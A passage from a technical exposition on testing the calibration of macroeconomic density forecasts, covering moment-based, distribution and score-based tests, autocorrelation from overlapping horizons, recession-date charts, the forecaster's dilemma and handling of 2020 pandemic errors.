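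In another experiment, volatility changed at random over time, but the forecaster assumed it was constant. The joint test rejected these forecasts only 28 percent of the time with 100 observations and 46 percent with 250. The test's autoregression describes the level of the errors, so it doesn't capture the tendency of large errors to follow large ones. Many of the rejections probably came from samples in which volatility stayed well above or below its long-run average, which moved the variance of the errors away from one. A version of the test restricted to large losses rejected the forecasts at most 20 percent of the time with 100 observations.

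### Dropping the autocorrelation restriction

Correct year-ahead forecasts made every quarter have autocorrelated errors, so the test must drop the restriction $\rho=0$. Applied researchers often keep the autoregression and test only whether its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. They compare the best-fitting autoregression with the best-fitting one that has $\mu=0$ and $\sigma^2=1-\rho^2$, and compare the test statistic with a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Knüppel cites five studies from 2004 to 2011 that did this, including two that examined the Bank of England's fan charts.

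The researcher has to re-estimate the autoregressive coefficient under the restriction. Using the unrestricted $\hat\rho$ in both likelihoods makes the variance part of the statistic too large by a factor of $(1+\rho^2)/(1-\rho^2)$, even when the errors do follow an autoregression. At $\rho=0.75$ that factor is about 3.6.

A deeper problem is that overlap creates a moving average in the errors, not an autoregression. Knüppel simulated the errors of correct two-step-ahead forecasts using a moving average with a coefficient of 0.9. With 1,000 observations, the nominal 5 percent test rejected calibration 2.3 percent of the time, and a larger sample would not bring the rate closer to 5 percent.

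The size of the distortion follows from the long-run variances. The fitted autoregression implies one long-run variance for the errors and another for their squares, and the moving average has different ones. The ratios of true to implied values are

$$\Omega_z\,\frac{1-\rho_1}{1+\rho_1}\quad\text{for the mean},\qquad \frac{\Omega_{z^2}}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho_1^2}{1+\rho_1^2}\quad\text{for the variance},$$

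where $\rho_1$ is the first autocorrelation. In the two-step design they are 0.67 and 0.90, so both parts of the statistic are too small, and a 5 percent test should reject 2.3 percent of the time, exactly as in the simulation. For year-ahead errors in the simple model of independent quarterly growth, the ratios are 0.57 and 0.77, and the rejection rate drops to about 1.2 percent.

A test that rarely rejects correct forecasts also rarely rejects wrong ones. With 96 year-ahead errors and a true mean of −0.5, the two-restriction test rejects about 29 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the separate mean test with the right standard error.

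### Testing raw moments

Knüppel proposed a joint test that allows for any pattern of short-lived autocorrelation and can include as many raw moments as the evaluator wants. A raw moment is the average of a power of the data, such as the average square or cube. The four-moment version works as follows.

1. Turn each PIT $u$ into a standardised PIT, $y=\sqrt{12}\,(u-\tfrac12)$. If the forecasts are correct, $y$ is uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, and the averages of $y$, $y^2$, $y^3$ and $y^4$ should be 0, 1, 0 and 1.8.
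2. Subtract these expected values from the sample averages and put the four differences in a vector $D$.
3. Estimate the long-run covariance matrix $\Omega$ of the four series, $y$, $y^2-1$, $y^3$ and $y^4-1.8$. Its diagonal contains their long-run variances, and the other entries show how strongly the sample moments move together.
4. Compute $T\,D'\,\Omega^{-1}D$ and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, whose 5 percent critical value is 9.49.

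If $y$ is symmetric around zero, its odd and even moments have zero long-run covariance. The evaluator can therefore compute one statistic from moments 1 and 3 and another from moments 2 and 4, then add them. This version had better size and power in the simulations. For the first two moments of the inverse-normal errors, it is the sum of the squared t-statistics from the mean and variance tests.

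The same method works in principle with inverse-normal errors, but their high powers are too erratic. An error of 3 adds 81 to the sum of fourth powers, while a standardised PIT can add at most 9. Under correct forecasts, the fourth power has a variance of 96 for inverse-normal errors and about 5.8 for standardised PITs, and the average for inverse-normal errors needs a much larger sample to become approximately normal.

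With 200 observations, the four-moment tests on inverse-normal errors rejected a correct model between 13 and 35 percent of the time, depending on the autocorrelation and on whether the test treated odd and even moments separately. With standardised PITs and separate odd and even moments, the rejection rate never exceeded about 7.3 percent, and it fell below 1 percent with 50 strongly autocorrelated observations.

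The next table shows how often four tests detected various faults in 100 forecasts, after Knüppel adjusted the critical values so that every test rejected a correct model 5 percent of the time. Outcomes were standard normal, and each equalled half of the previous one plus a shock. This design is the closest to a year-ahead evaluation because the long-run variance of the series is 3, compared with 4 for year-ahead errors in the simple model. The two moment tests use standardised PITs.

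| Fault in the forecast | Two-restriction test | Skewness and kurtosis test | Two moments | Four moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre too low by 0.5 | 72% | 5% | 61% | 35% |
| Standard deviation a third too small | 99% | 5% | 87% | 67% |
| Standard deviation half as large again | 89% | 5% | 94% | 79% |
| Skewed, with the right mean and variance | 32% | 54% | 5% | 31% |
| Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom, right variance | 4% | 36% | 14% | 13% |
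| Three peaks, with the first four moments right | 11% | 22% | 10% | 75% |

The two-restriction test is good at detecting errors in centre and width, partly because the data here follow an autoregression. The four-moment test covers more faults, but adding the third and fourth moments cuts its power against a wrong centre from 61 to 35 percent. Its power against forecasts with three peaks comes from how the moments vary together, since the average fourth power alone is almost the same as for a correct forecast.

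Stronger autocorrelation changes the ranking of the tests. With 100 forecasts, and with each outcome keeping 90 percent of its previous value, the four-moment test detected standard deviations that were a third too small only 1 percent of the time, while the two-restriction test still detected them 55 percent of the time.

Knüppel also applied the tests to 385 monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the Swiss franc and the US dollar. Each forecast was a normal distribution with a mean of no change and a variance based on the previous eight years. At a horizon of two months, the four-moment test gave a p-value of 0.027, while the two-moment and two-restriction tests gave 0.073 and 0.085. At three months, the four-moment test was again the only one to reject calibration.

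Forecast distributions that were too wide could explain much of this result without any fault in their shape, so the higher moments may not have been needed to detect the problem. The variance of the inverse-normal errors was only 0.78 at two months and 0.77 at three. A separate variance test, using the standard error that overlap implies for normal errors, would have given p-values of about 0.01 and 0.03 respectively.

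### Skewness and fat tails

Central banks often publish skewed forecasts made from two halves of normal distributions with different widths. In the simulations, one such forecast had the right mean and standard deviation but a skewness of about 0.7, although outcomes were symmetric. Its inverse-normal errors had a mean of −0.03 and a variance of 1.3. The variance test would eventually reject calibration, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the distributions were too narrow. The errors also had a skewness of about −1.1, which indicates that the fault is the forecast's skew.

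For independent errors, the Jarque-Bera test checks the shape directly. With $S$ for the sample skewness and $K$ for the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the errors after centring and scaling them to variance one, its statistic is

$$\frac{T}{6}S^2+\frac{T}{24}(K-3)^2,$$

which has approximately a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom if the errors are normal. The Doornik-Hansen test, which Wu and Griffin use, also combines skewness and kurtosis.

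Crisóstomo and Couso (2017), in *Financial density forecasts*, compared 15 methods of forecasting the Spanish stock index IBEX 35 a month ahead, using 254 non-overlapping forecasts. One method assumed that prices followed a lognormal distribution, with volatility estimated from the past five years. Its inverse-normal errors had a mean of 0.04, a variance of 0.98 and an autocorrelation of 0.06, so the joint test gave a p-value of 0.71. But the errors were skewed to the left with fat tails, and the Jarque-Bera test gave a p-value of 0.001. That test rejected seven of the 15 methods at the 5 percent level, including six that had passed the joint test.

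Overlap makes both shape measures less precise. In the simple model, 96 year-ahead errors give standard errors of 0.36 for skewness and 0.66 for kurtosis, compared with 0.25 and 0.50 for independent errors. The ordinary Jarque-Bera test would therefore reject correct year-ahead forecasts too often. Bai and Ng's normality test for autocorrelated data, listed in the table as the skewness and kurtosis test, avoids this problem in large samples.

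Fat tails are hard to detect with any of these tests. The 36 percent in the table is for a forecast with fatter tails than the outcomes, which gives errors with thin tails. Knüppel found that the Bai-Ng test has very little power in the more worrying case, when outcomes have fatter tails than the forecast. Sample kurtosis depends on a few extreme errors and tends to be too low in short samples, so finding no excess kurtosis in a short evaluation is weak evidence that a normal forecast describes the tails well.

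### Comparing the whole distribution

Other tests compare the whole distribution of the PITs with the uniform distribution, not just a few moments. For each level $r$ between 0 and 1, they take the share of PITs at or below $r$ and subtract $r$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest absolute difference, and the Cramér-von Mises test averages the squared differences over all levels. The Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to levels near 0 and 1, so it is more sensitive in the tails. Checking only the average PIT can miss errors in the forecast's width or tails, because Berkowitz proved that the average equals one half whenever the forecast and outcome distributions are symmetric about the same centre.

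With 96 independent forecasts, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects at the 5 percent level if any difference exceeds about 0.14. That limit is too low for overlapping forecasts. In the simple model, the share of year-ahead outcomes below the forecast median has a standard error of 0.089, compared with 0.051 for independent forecasts. The share differs from one half by more than 0.14 about 12 percent of the time even if the forecasts are correct, so the test as a whole must reject at least that often.

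Rossi and Sekhposyan's tests, published in final form in 2019, treat estimation error as part of the null hypothesis and include a correction for overlap. The researcher chooses a grid of levels and records, for each forecast, whether the PIT was at or below each level. The researcher then estimates the long-run covariance matrix of these records with the Newey-West method, draws many normal vectors with that covariance, and notes the largest absolute entry of each. The value that only 5 percent of these maxima exceed, divided by the square root of the number of forecasts, replaces the 0.14. In their simulations with two-step-ahead forecasts, the corrected tests rejected correct models slightly too often, mainly when the window used to estimate the model was short.

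They also tested the average density forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1981 to 2011. The tests rejected the inflation forecasts for the current and following years, but the output growth forecasts for the current year only. These rejections are weaker than they look, because the critical values assumed independent PITs even though forecasters revised their forecasts for the same calendar year every quarter.

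Other evidence supports the rejection for next year's inflation. Outcomes averaged 0.69 points below the forecast mean, with a t-statistic of −5.4 after allowing for autocorrelation. When Rossi and Sekhposyan shifted every distribution by that amount, the forecasts passed. A test of the mean would have found this fault and its size without the follow-up required after the distribution test.

### Large errors that cluster

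A forecaster who misses changes in volatility can pass all three tests. The regression described earlier, of $z^2$ on its previous value, checks for this fault directly, as does a Ljung-Box test on several lags of $z^2$.

The signal is often weak. In the earlier example of a volatility shift, the errors have a variance of 0.4 in the calm decade and 1.6 in the turbulent one. Within each decade, the autocorrelation of the squares around their overall average of 1 is only about 0.12 at every lag, roughly one standard error with 96 one-quarter-ahead errors. The shift also raises the kurtosis to about 4.1, roughly two standard errors above 3. A shape test may therefore reject when a single-lag test for clustering does not, so fat tails do not prove that the shape of each individual distribution was wrong.

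Knüppel suggests extending the raw-moments test to cover this case. Each series in the test, such as $y^2-1$, gets its value from $h$ periods earlier as an extra regressor, and the null hypothesis is that all the coefficients are zero. The extended test would cover the moments and the dependence beyond the horizon together, but its size and power are unknown.

### Tests based on scores

Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, compare a forecast's actual score with the score expected under the forecast distribution. With the negative log score, where lower is better, a narrow distribution implies a low expected score. If the actual scores are higher than expected on average, the forecaster was overconfident. The test regresses the difference between the actual and expected scores on a constant, with standard errors that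 allow for autocorrelation.

For a single variable with a normal forecast, the score test is equivalent to the variance test. The score is $\ln(s\sqrt{2\pi})+z^2/2$, and the last term should average one half if the forecast is right, so the difference between the actual and expected scores is $(z^2-1)/2$. The score test adds information when the forecast is not normal. If outcomes are normal and the forecast is a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the right mean and variance, the actual log scores are worse than expected by about 0.07 on average, which is less than one standard error with 96 independent forecasts.

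A more powerful version of the test computes the probability that the forecast gave to a score at least as good as the actual one. These probabilities should be uniform. For a normal forecast they equal $2\Phi(|z|)-1$, so they depend on the size of each error but not its sign. Too many values near both 0 and 1 mean that errors were often much smaller or much larger than expected, as happens when a forecaster ignores changes in volatility. The test can miss skewness, and even a forecaster whose outcomes all fell above the forecast median could pass.

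These tests are mainly useful for checking several variables at once. Suppose the errors for growth and unemployment have a correlation of −0.6, but the forecaster treats them as independent. The forecast can still pass every test on a single variable. Its average log score also matches the expected value, because the score depends only on $z_1^2+z_2^2$, which averages 2 whatever the correlation. The test for uniformity can detect the fault, because the two errors tend to be large together, which changes the distribution of that sum. If the forecaster instead announces a correlation of −0.6 and the true one is zero, the average score is about 0.56 worse than expected, and both the average-score test and the uniformity test can reject the forecast.

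Many joint forecasts exist only as simulated draws, with no formula for the density. For these, Knüppel and colleagues recommend the energy score, which uses the distances between the draws and the outcome.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Some forecasts, such as those of the climatological forecaster described earlier, pass every calibration test because they are calibrated, but are still much worse than they could be. Knüppel writes the same case as an outcome $y=n+\varepsilon$, the sum of two independent standard normal variables. A forecaster who knows $n$ announces a normal distribution with mean $n$ and variance 1, and one who does not know $n$ announces one with mean 0 and variance 2.

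The second forecast is also auto-calibrated, meaning nobody could improve it using only the information it contains. Shifting, widening or reshaping it would make it worse.

A proper scoring rule can separate the two, because it rewards sharpness as well as calibration. The better-informed forecast's average log score is higher by $\tfrac12\ln2\approx0.35$, so it typically gives the outcome about 41 percent more density. The difference in scores has a standard deviation of about 0.71 per forecast, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors with 17 independent forecasts.

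Scores and calibration tests can also rank real forecasts differently. In Crisóstomo and Couso's comparison, a distribution derived directly from option prices failed the joint test with a p-value of 0.002, while the five-year lognormal model passed. Yet the option-based forecasts assigned about 8 percent more density to the outcomes on average, so they scored better.

Scoring needs a rival forecast, but an evaluator without one can regress the normalised errors on variables that were known at the time of the forecast. In the example, the less informed forecaster's errors have a correlation of 0.71 with $n$, so anyone with data on $n$ would find the omission quickly. The regression can only show that the forecaster missed a variable if the evaluator thinks to include it.

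## Plotting normalised errors against recession dates

A mean or variance reduces a series of errors to one number. A chart of the errors over time, with recessions shaded, shows when forecasts missed and whether the economy was in recession at the time. But the chart is easy to over-interpret, because samples contain few recessions and economists identify recessions from the same outcomes the forecaster was trying to predict.

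### Building the chart

The chart plots the normalised error $z$ against time, with horizontal lines at 0 and $\pm1.645$. If the forecasts are correct, $z$ is standard normal, so about 10 percent of the errors should fall outside the outer lines, half above and half below.

Clark plotted one-quarter-ahead normalised errors with 90 percent lines, and credits Giordani and Villani with noting that such charts can reveal faults that PIT histograms miss. Clark's main figure compares the rolling steady-state model with and without stochastic volatility. With constant variance, the federal funds rate errors have a variance of 0.407. If these errors were normal, only about one of the 95 would fall outside the lines, compared with the nine or ten expected if the forecasts were calibrated. With stochastic volatility, the variance is 0.759, and five or six normal errors would fall outside.

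Even with stochastic volatility, the growth errors stay negative for an extended period in the early 1990s, and the unemployment errors show a similar pattern. The autocorrelation test on the growth errors gives only weak evidence of a problem (a coefficient of 0.182, p = 0.063) and does not show when it occurred. The chart shows the timing, but long runs also happen by chance. Among 95 independent errors, there is about an even chance of at least one run of six or more negative values, and about a 4 percent chance of a run of ten or more.

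Runs are even longer in year-ahead errors because the forecast periods overlap. In the simple model of independent quarterly growth, neighbouring errors have the same sign 77 percent of the time, so the average run lasts more than four quarters, compared with two for independent errors.

*Macroeconomic Uncertainty Indices Based on Nowcast and Forecast Error Distributions* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2015) includes a related chart. Its index measures how unusual each forecast error is relative to the overall distribution of errors, whereas $z$ compares the error with the distribution the forecaster announced for that period. A large error in a year when the forecaster announced high uncertainty would stand out in their index but not in a chart of $z$.

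### How economists date recessions

Most charts of US data use the recession dates set by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The committee has set these dates since 1978. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks at income, employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, without a fixed formula. In recent decades it has put the most weight on payroll employment and on real personal income excluding government transfers, according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*. A short decline can still count if it is very deep, which is why the two-month collapse of 2020 is classed as a recession.

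The press often uses a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which the 2001 recession would not meet. Britain usually uses this rule too, while the euro area has a dating committee similar to the NBER's. Researchers also use algorithms that look for peaks and troughs in a series such as industrial production, or models in which the economy switches between two states. The choice of method can matter for mild recessions. Qin and Qu (2026), in *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data*, fitted a two-state model to US GDP growth from 1972 to 2019, and it essentially missed the recession of the early 2000s. When they applied the same kind of model to 30 components of GDP, it found every NBER recession.

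The NBER committee waits until it is sure before announcing the date of a peak or trough, and it has never had to change a date it announced. For the six recessions since 1980, it announced peaks 4 to 12 months after they occurred (about 7 on average) and troughs 8 to 21 months after (about 15 on average). It announced the December 2007 peak only on 1 December 2008, so forecasters in the autumn of 2008 had no official date for it.

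Chung (2023), in *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession*, reconstructed the official recession status known in each month, assuming that the last announced state continued until the next announcement. That status remained "recession" for 15 months after the trough of June 2009. Final dates are fine for shading a chart of the past, but a forecaster could not have used them to adjust the forecasts.

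The shading should run from the quarter after the peak to the quarter of the trough, because the NBER treats the peak as the end of the expansion and the trough as the end of the recession. The NBER chooses the quarters separately from the months. The last monthly peak was in February 2020 but the quarterly peak was in the fourth quarter of 2019, so converting the month to a quarter would start the shading one quarter late.

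### Origin date or target date

Clark's one-quarter-ahead forecasts are for the quarter in which the forecaster makes them, so each has only one date to plot. A year-ahead forecast has two dates, its origin (the quarter in which the forecaster makes it) and its target date (the last quarter of the year it covers). In the quarterly chronology, the 1990–91 recession covers the last quarter of 1990 and the first quarter of 1991. Under Clark's timing, five year-ahead growth forecasts cover at least one of those quarters.

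| Forecast made in | Last quarter covered | Recession quarters covered | Plotted at origin | Plotted at target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 Q1 | 1990 Q4 | 1 | before the recession | inside |
| 1990 Q2 | 1991 Q1 | 2 | before | inside |
| 1990 Q3 | 1991 Q2 | 2 | before | after |
| 1990 Q4 | 1991 Q3 | 2 | inside | after |
| 1991 Q1 | 1991 Q4 | 1 | inside | after |

It is better to plot the errors by target date than by origin date. Origin dates put three of the five errors before the recession, which makes large errors look like early warnings, even though nobody could have seen them until the outcomes arrived a year later. Target dates avoid this problem but put three of the five errors after the recession, so a reader might conclude that the forecaster handled the recession well and misjudged the recovery. Adding a lighter shade over the three quarters after each recession would mark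 every growth forecast that the recession affected.

Unemployment needs separate treatment because it often keeps rising after a recession ends. The NBER dates recessions by the direction of economic activity, not its level. Unemployment rose for another 15 months after the trough of March 1991, so a forecaster who expected it to fall with the recovery would have made most of the errors outside the shaded recession period.

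### Faults that cancel in the full sample

In the United States, expansions have lasted about six times as long as recessions, according to Chung, so roughly 15 percent of quarters are recession quarters. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a mean of zero throughout, but a variance of 0.8 in expansions and 2.13 in recessions. The overall variance is

$$0.85\times0.8+0.15\times2.13\approx1.$$

The variance test detects no problem, and interval coverage also looks right. If the errors are normal within each group, about 7 percent fall outside the 90 percent lines in expansions and 26 percent in recessions, or just under 10 percent overall. Yet the distributions were about 12 percent too wide in expansions, and the predictive standard deviations should have been almost 50 percent larger in recessions, the worst time for a central bank to understate uncertainty. On the chart, the points would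 stay near zero for years and then scatter widely in the shaded recessions.

Biases can cancel in the same way. If recessions make up 15% of the sample, errors that average $+0.15$ in expansions and $-0.85$ in recessions have an overall mean of zero. Unlike a correctly measured difference between expansions and recessions in the errors' spread around zero, this pattern can occur even when the forecasts have no fault, as explained below.

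### One recession, several errors

In the simple model, two successive quarterly shocks of $-3$ standard deviations produce three normalised errors of $-3$ and two of $-1.5$, because the forecast periods overlap. The chart then shows five misses in a row for one event, and the forecaster made most of these forecasts before the event was visible in the data.

A single recession can also move the full-sample results. In a sample of 100 errors, four errors of $-3$ contribute $-0.12$ to the mean and $0.36$ to the average square. With 100 overlapping errors from correct forecasts, the standard error of the average square is about 0.23, so one recession can account for a deviation of one and a half standard errors.

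Few samples contain enough recessions to establish how the errors behave in them. Clark's outcomes run from 1985 to the third quarter of 2008, and eight of the 95 quarters are recession quarters. They come from three recessions, the last of which had not ended when the sample did. The average square of eight independent standard normal errors falls between 0.27 and 2.19 in 95 percent of samples. A value of 2.1 in the recession quarters would therefore be weak evidence of miscalibration, even if choosing those quarters did not itself distort the result.

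### The forecaster's dilemma

Picking out the periods in which the economy did badly distorts the evaluation, because the forecasts for those periods will tend to have been too optimistic even if every distribution was correct. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with a simple model that is easy to restate in terms of annual growth.

Suppose growth averages 2 percent with a standard deviation of 1.84 percentage points, and a third of its variance is predictable. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts a normal distribution centred on it, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Over all years, the normalised errors have mean 0 and variance 1.

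Now look only at years in which growth was $-1.67$ percent, two standard deviations below average. Part of the shortfall was predictable and the rest was bad luck. Since a third of the variance is predictable, the forecaster had on average foreseen a third of the shortfall and announced a mean of 0.78 percent. The average error is $-2.45$ points, or $-1.63$ predictive standard deviations. In general, if $\sigma^2$ is the unpredictable share of the variance and growth was $k$ of its own standard deviations from average, the perfect forecaster's normalised errors have

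$$E(z\mid k)=\sigma k,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(z\mid k)=1-\sigma^2.$$

The next table treats the worst 15 percent of years, those with growth below about 0.1 percent, as recessions.

| The perfect forecaster's errors | Mean | Average square | Variance around the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 15 percent of years | −1.27 | 2.07 | 0.46 |
| Other 85 percent | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| All years | 0 | 1 | 1 |

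The average squares of 2.07 and 0.81 are almost the same as the 2.13 and 0.8 in the example of cancelling faults, so a forecaster with no faults can produce the pattern that seemed to show distributions too narrow in recessions and too wide in expansions. The means help to tell the two cases apart, because the recession errors in the earlier example fall on both sides of zero, while selection makes nearly all of them negative. Selection also leaves them less spread out than a standard normal variable. Real recession dates depend on several indicators as well as GDP, so the effect is usually weaker than in this table, but in the same direction.

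The distortion is larger when the outcome is less predictable. If only a tenth of the variance in growth were unpredictable, the average error in the two-standard-deviation years would be $-0.63$ instead of $-1.63$. Lerch and colleagues list macroeconomic forecasts among those likely to be affected, because so little of the economy's movement is predictable.

Judging forecasters only on recessions also rewards the wrong ones. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a perfect forecaster and an "extremist", whose forecasts were always 2.5 units too high. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, against 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist did better, with 1.61 against 2.12. A forecaster who expected to be judged only on recessions would score best by predicting one every year.

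The same reversal appeared in their comparison of US growth forecasts for 1985 to 2011. Four quarters ahead, an autoregression with changing coefficients and stochastic volatility had a better log score than one with constant variance (1.019 against 1.120, where lower is better), though the difference was not significant. In the weakest tenth of quarters, the constant-variance model scored much better, with 2.010 against 3.323. For inflation, when they kept only the quarters with the highest values, all four models seemed to predict the current quarter less well than the quarter a year ahead, which makes little sense.

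The stochastic-volatility model may still be overconfident in downturns, but these results show that a comparison restricted to bad quarters cannot establish this, because a forecaster who always expected trouble could also perform best in it.

Evaluators who care most about low growth can use a weighted score that keeps every quarter. For each growth threshold up to, say, 0.1 percent, the score takes the forecast probability of growth at or below the threshold, subtracts 1 if growth was that low and 0 if not, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares. A forecaster who constantly predicts disaster is therefore penalised in every normal quarter. By this measure the stochastic-volatility autoregression was again better than the constant-variance one at four quarters, 0.062 against 0.068. In the simulations, however, the weighting did little to increase the power of tests. When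 no outcome falls in the region of interest, the forecast that gave that region the least probability scores best, whether or not that probability was right.

### Grouping forecasts by what was known

A correct forecast has normalised errors with mean 0 and variance 1 given anything the forecaster knew at the time. An evaluator can therefore group the forecasts by information available when they were made and run the usual tests in each group. In the growth example, the 15 percent of years with the lowest forecasts had average growth of only 0.35 percent, so this group still consists largely of weak years, but the perfect forecaster's errors in this group have mean 0 and variance 1.

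A real-time recession probability is a natural way to form the groups. Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2016), in *Forecasting U.S. Recessions and Economic Activity*, estimate one from the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates:

$$p_t=\Phi(a+b\times\text{spread}_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability, at quarter $t$, of a recession $h$ quarters later. At horizons of three quarters or more, this model compared well with versions that had more predictors. To cope with the NBER's delays, they estimate $a$ and $b$ only on data up to the latest official turning point and then insert today's spread, which is available at once. By contrast, many of the monthly series that the NBER committee follows appear one to two months after the month they describe, as *nowcasting recession risk* points out.

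The evaluator can then regress $z_t$ and $z_t^2-1$ on a constant and the recession probability at the forecast's origin, with standard errors that allow for overlap. If the forecasts are correct, the constant and slope are zero in both regressions. A positive slope in the second regression would mean that the distributions were narrower, relative to the size of the errors, when a recession was likely than at other times.

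These tests avoid the selection problem, but there are still few recessions to test on. Suppose 15 of 100 year-ahead forecasts have a high recession probability and come in three runs of five. In the simple model, the average squared normalised error in this group has a standard error of about 0.55, so a true variance of 2.1 would be only two standard errors above the calibrated value of one.

The groups also depend on which recessions were foreseeable. Chung estimated real-time recession probabilities up to 12 months ahead from 25 economic and financial series. The 2007–2009 recession was largely predictable, but the pandemic recession was not. Forecasts made shortly before the pandemic would therefore mostly fall in the low-probability group, and their errors would make the distributions for apparently safe years look too narrow.

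Recession quarters are a legitimate group for testing one kind of forecast, a distribution that the forecaster explicitly issued as conditional on a recession. Kotchoni and Stevanovic produce conditional point forecasts, a "pessimistic" one that assumes a recession at the horizon and an "optimistic" one that assumes none. The pessimistic forecast should be right on average in recessions because it already assumes one.

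### Tests for calibration that changes over time

A reader who notices a bad stretch on the chart and tests only that stretch has chosen the sample by its errors, so the p-value is too small. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013) raise this objection to hand-picked periods in *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities* and offer a test that searches the whole sample and adjusts for the search.

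For each level $r$ between 0 and 1, let $D(\tau,r)$ be the number of PITs at or below $r$ in the first fraction $\tau$ of the sample, minus the number expected, divided by the square root of the total number of forecasts. The test computes

$$\left[D(\tau,r)-\tau D(1,r)\right]^2+D(1,r)^2.$$

The first term measures how far the early part of the sample differs from the whole, and the second measures miscalibration over the full sample. If 60 percent of outcomes fall below the forecast median in the first half and 40 percent in the second, the second term is zero at the median but the first is not. The test statistic is either the largest value or the average over all levels and dates. Simulated critical values account for the search over levels and dates, estimated parameters and the dependence between multi-step errors.

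In simulations, the new test had more power than a full-sample test when the fault changed over time, and less when it was constant. The new test compares the sample before and after a single date. A fault that appears briefly in every recession leaves little difference between the two parts, so the regression on a recession probability suits that case better.

Rossi and Sekhposyan applied the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and it rejected the same three sets of forecasts as their whole-distribution tests described earlier. For current-year inflation, the evidence of a change was strongest in the second quarter of 1979, shortly before Paul Volcker began to bring inflation down as chair of the Federal Reserve. The distributions were much better calibrated before that date than afterwards, when forecasters gave too much probability to extreme outcomes. A histogram for the full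 period, 1968 to 2011, shows the miscalibration but not that the early forecasts were better.

For next-year inflation, the most likely date of the change was in the mid-1990s, after which the forecasters judged the risk of high inflation better. Neither date is tied to a recession, so a reader who looked only at the shaded parts of the chart could have missed both changes.

### The pandemic quarters

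The errors for 2020 are so large that researchers have to decide how to treat them before computing anything else. Some leave them out. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023) reports separate results for July 2001 to December 2019, including year-ahead forecasts. Qin and Qu end their GDP comparison in 2019 so that the pandemic does not dominate it, although their larger 94-series model runs to 2024.

Leaving out the pandemic is also a selection by outcome, and it makes the remaining forecast distributions look too wide. If an evaluator deletes the four largest of 96 independent errors from a correct forecaster, the average square of the rest is about 0.79 instead of 1. Excluding fixed dates for a reason outside the forecasts is easier to defend than excluding whatever looks extreme, but the result then describes calibration only in the absence of a pandemic. The exclusion must also be based on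 the years that the forecasts cover. The six year-ahead growth forecasts made from the second quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2020 include the collapse in the first half of 2020 or the rebound that followed.

Other researchers keep the whole sample. *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023) evaluates forecasts from 1977 to early 2022 and plots the running total of the difference in log scores between two models. A jump in 2020 shows how much of the final difference comes from the pandemic. The paper also explains that errors from before and after 2020 are not fully comparable, because a model gives extreme outcomes more probability once its estimation sample contains similar ones.

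Stochastic volatility alone does not solve the problem. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) notes that the usual version treats changes in volatility as highly persistent. After one extreme quarter, such a model can keep producing very wide distributions, and the chart would show a few very large errors followed by a long stretch of errors close to zero. Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens (2022) therefore added an outlier component, which multiplies the standard deviation of a single quarter's shock. The multiplier is normally 1 but can occasionally rise as high as 20, without necessarily widening the next quarter's forecast.

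The component is also useful outside the pandemic. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) found occasional extreme observations before 2020, even after allowing volatility to change over time.
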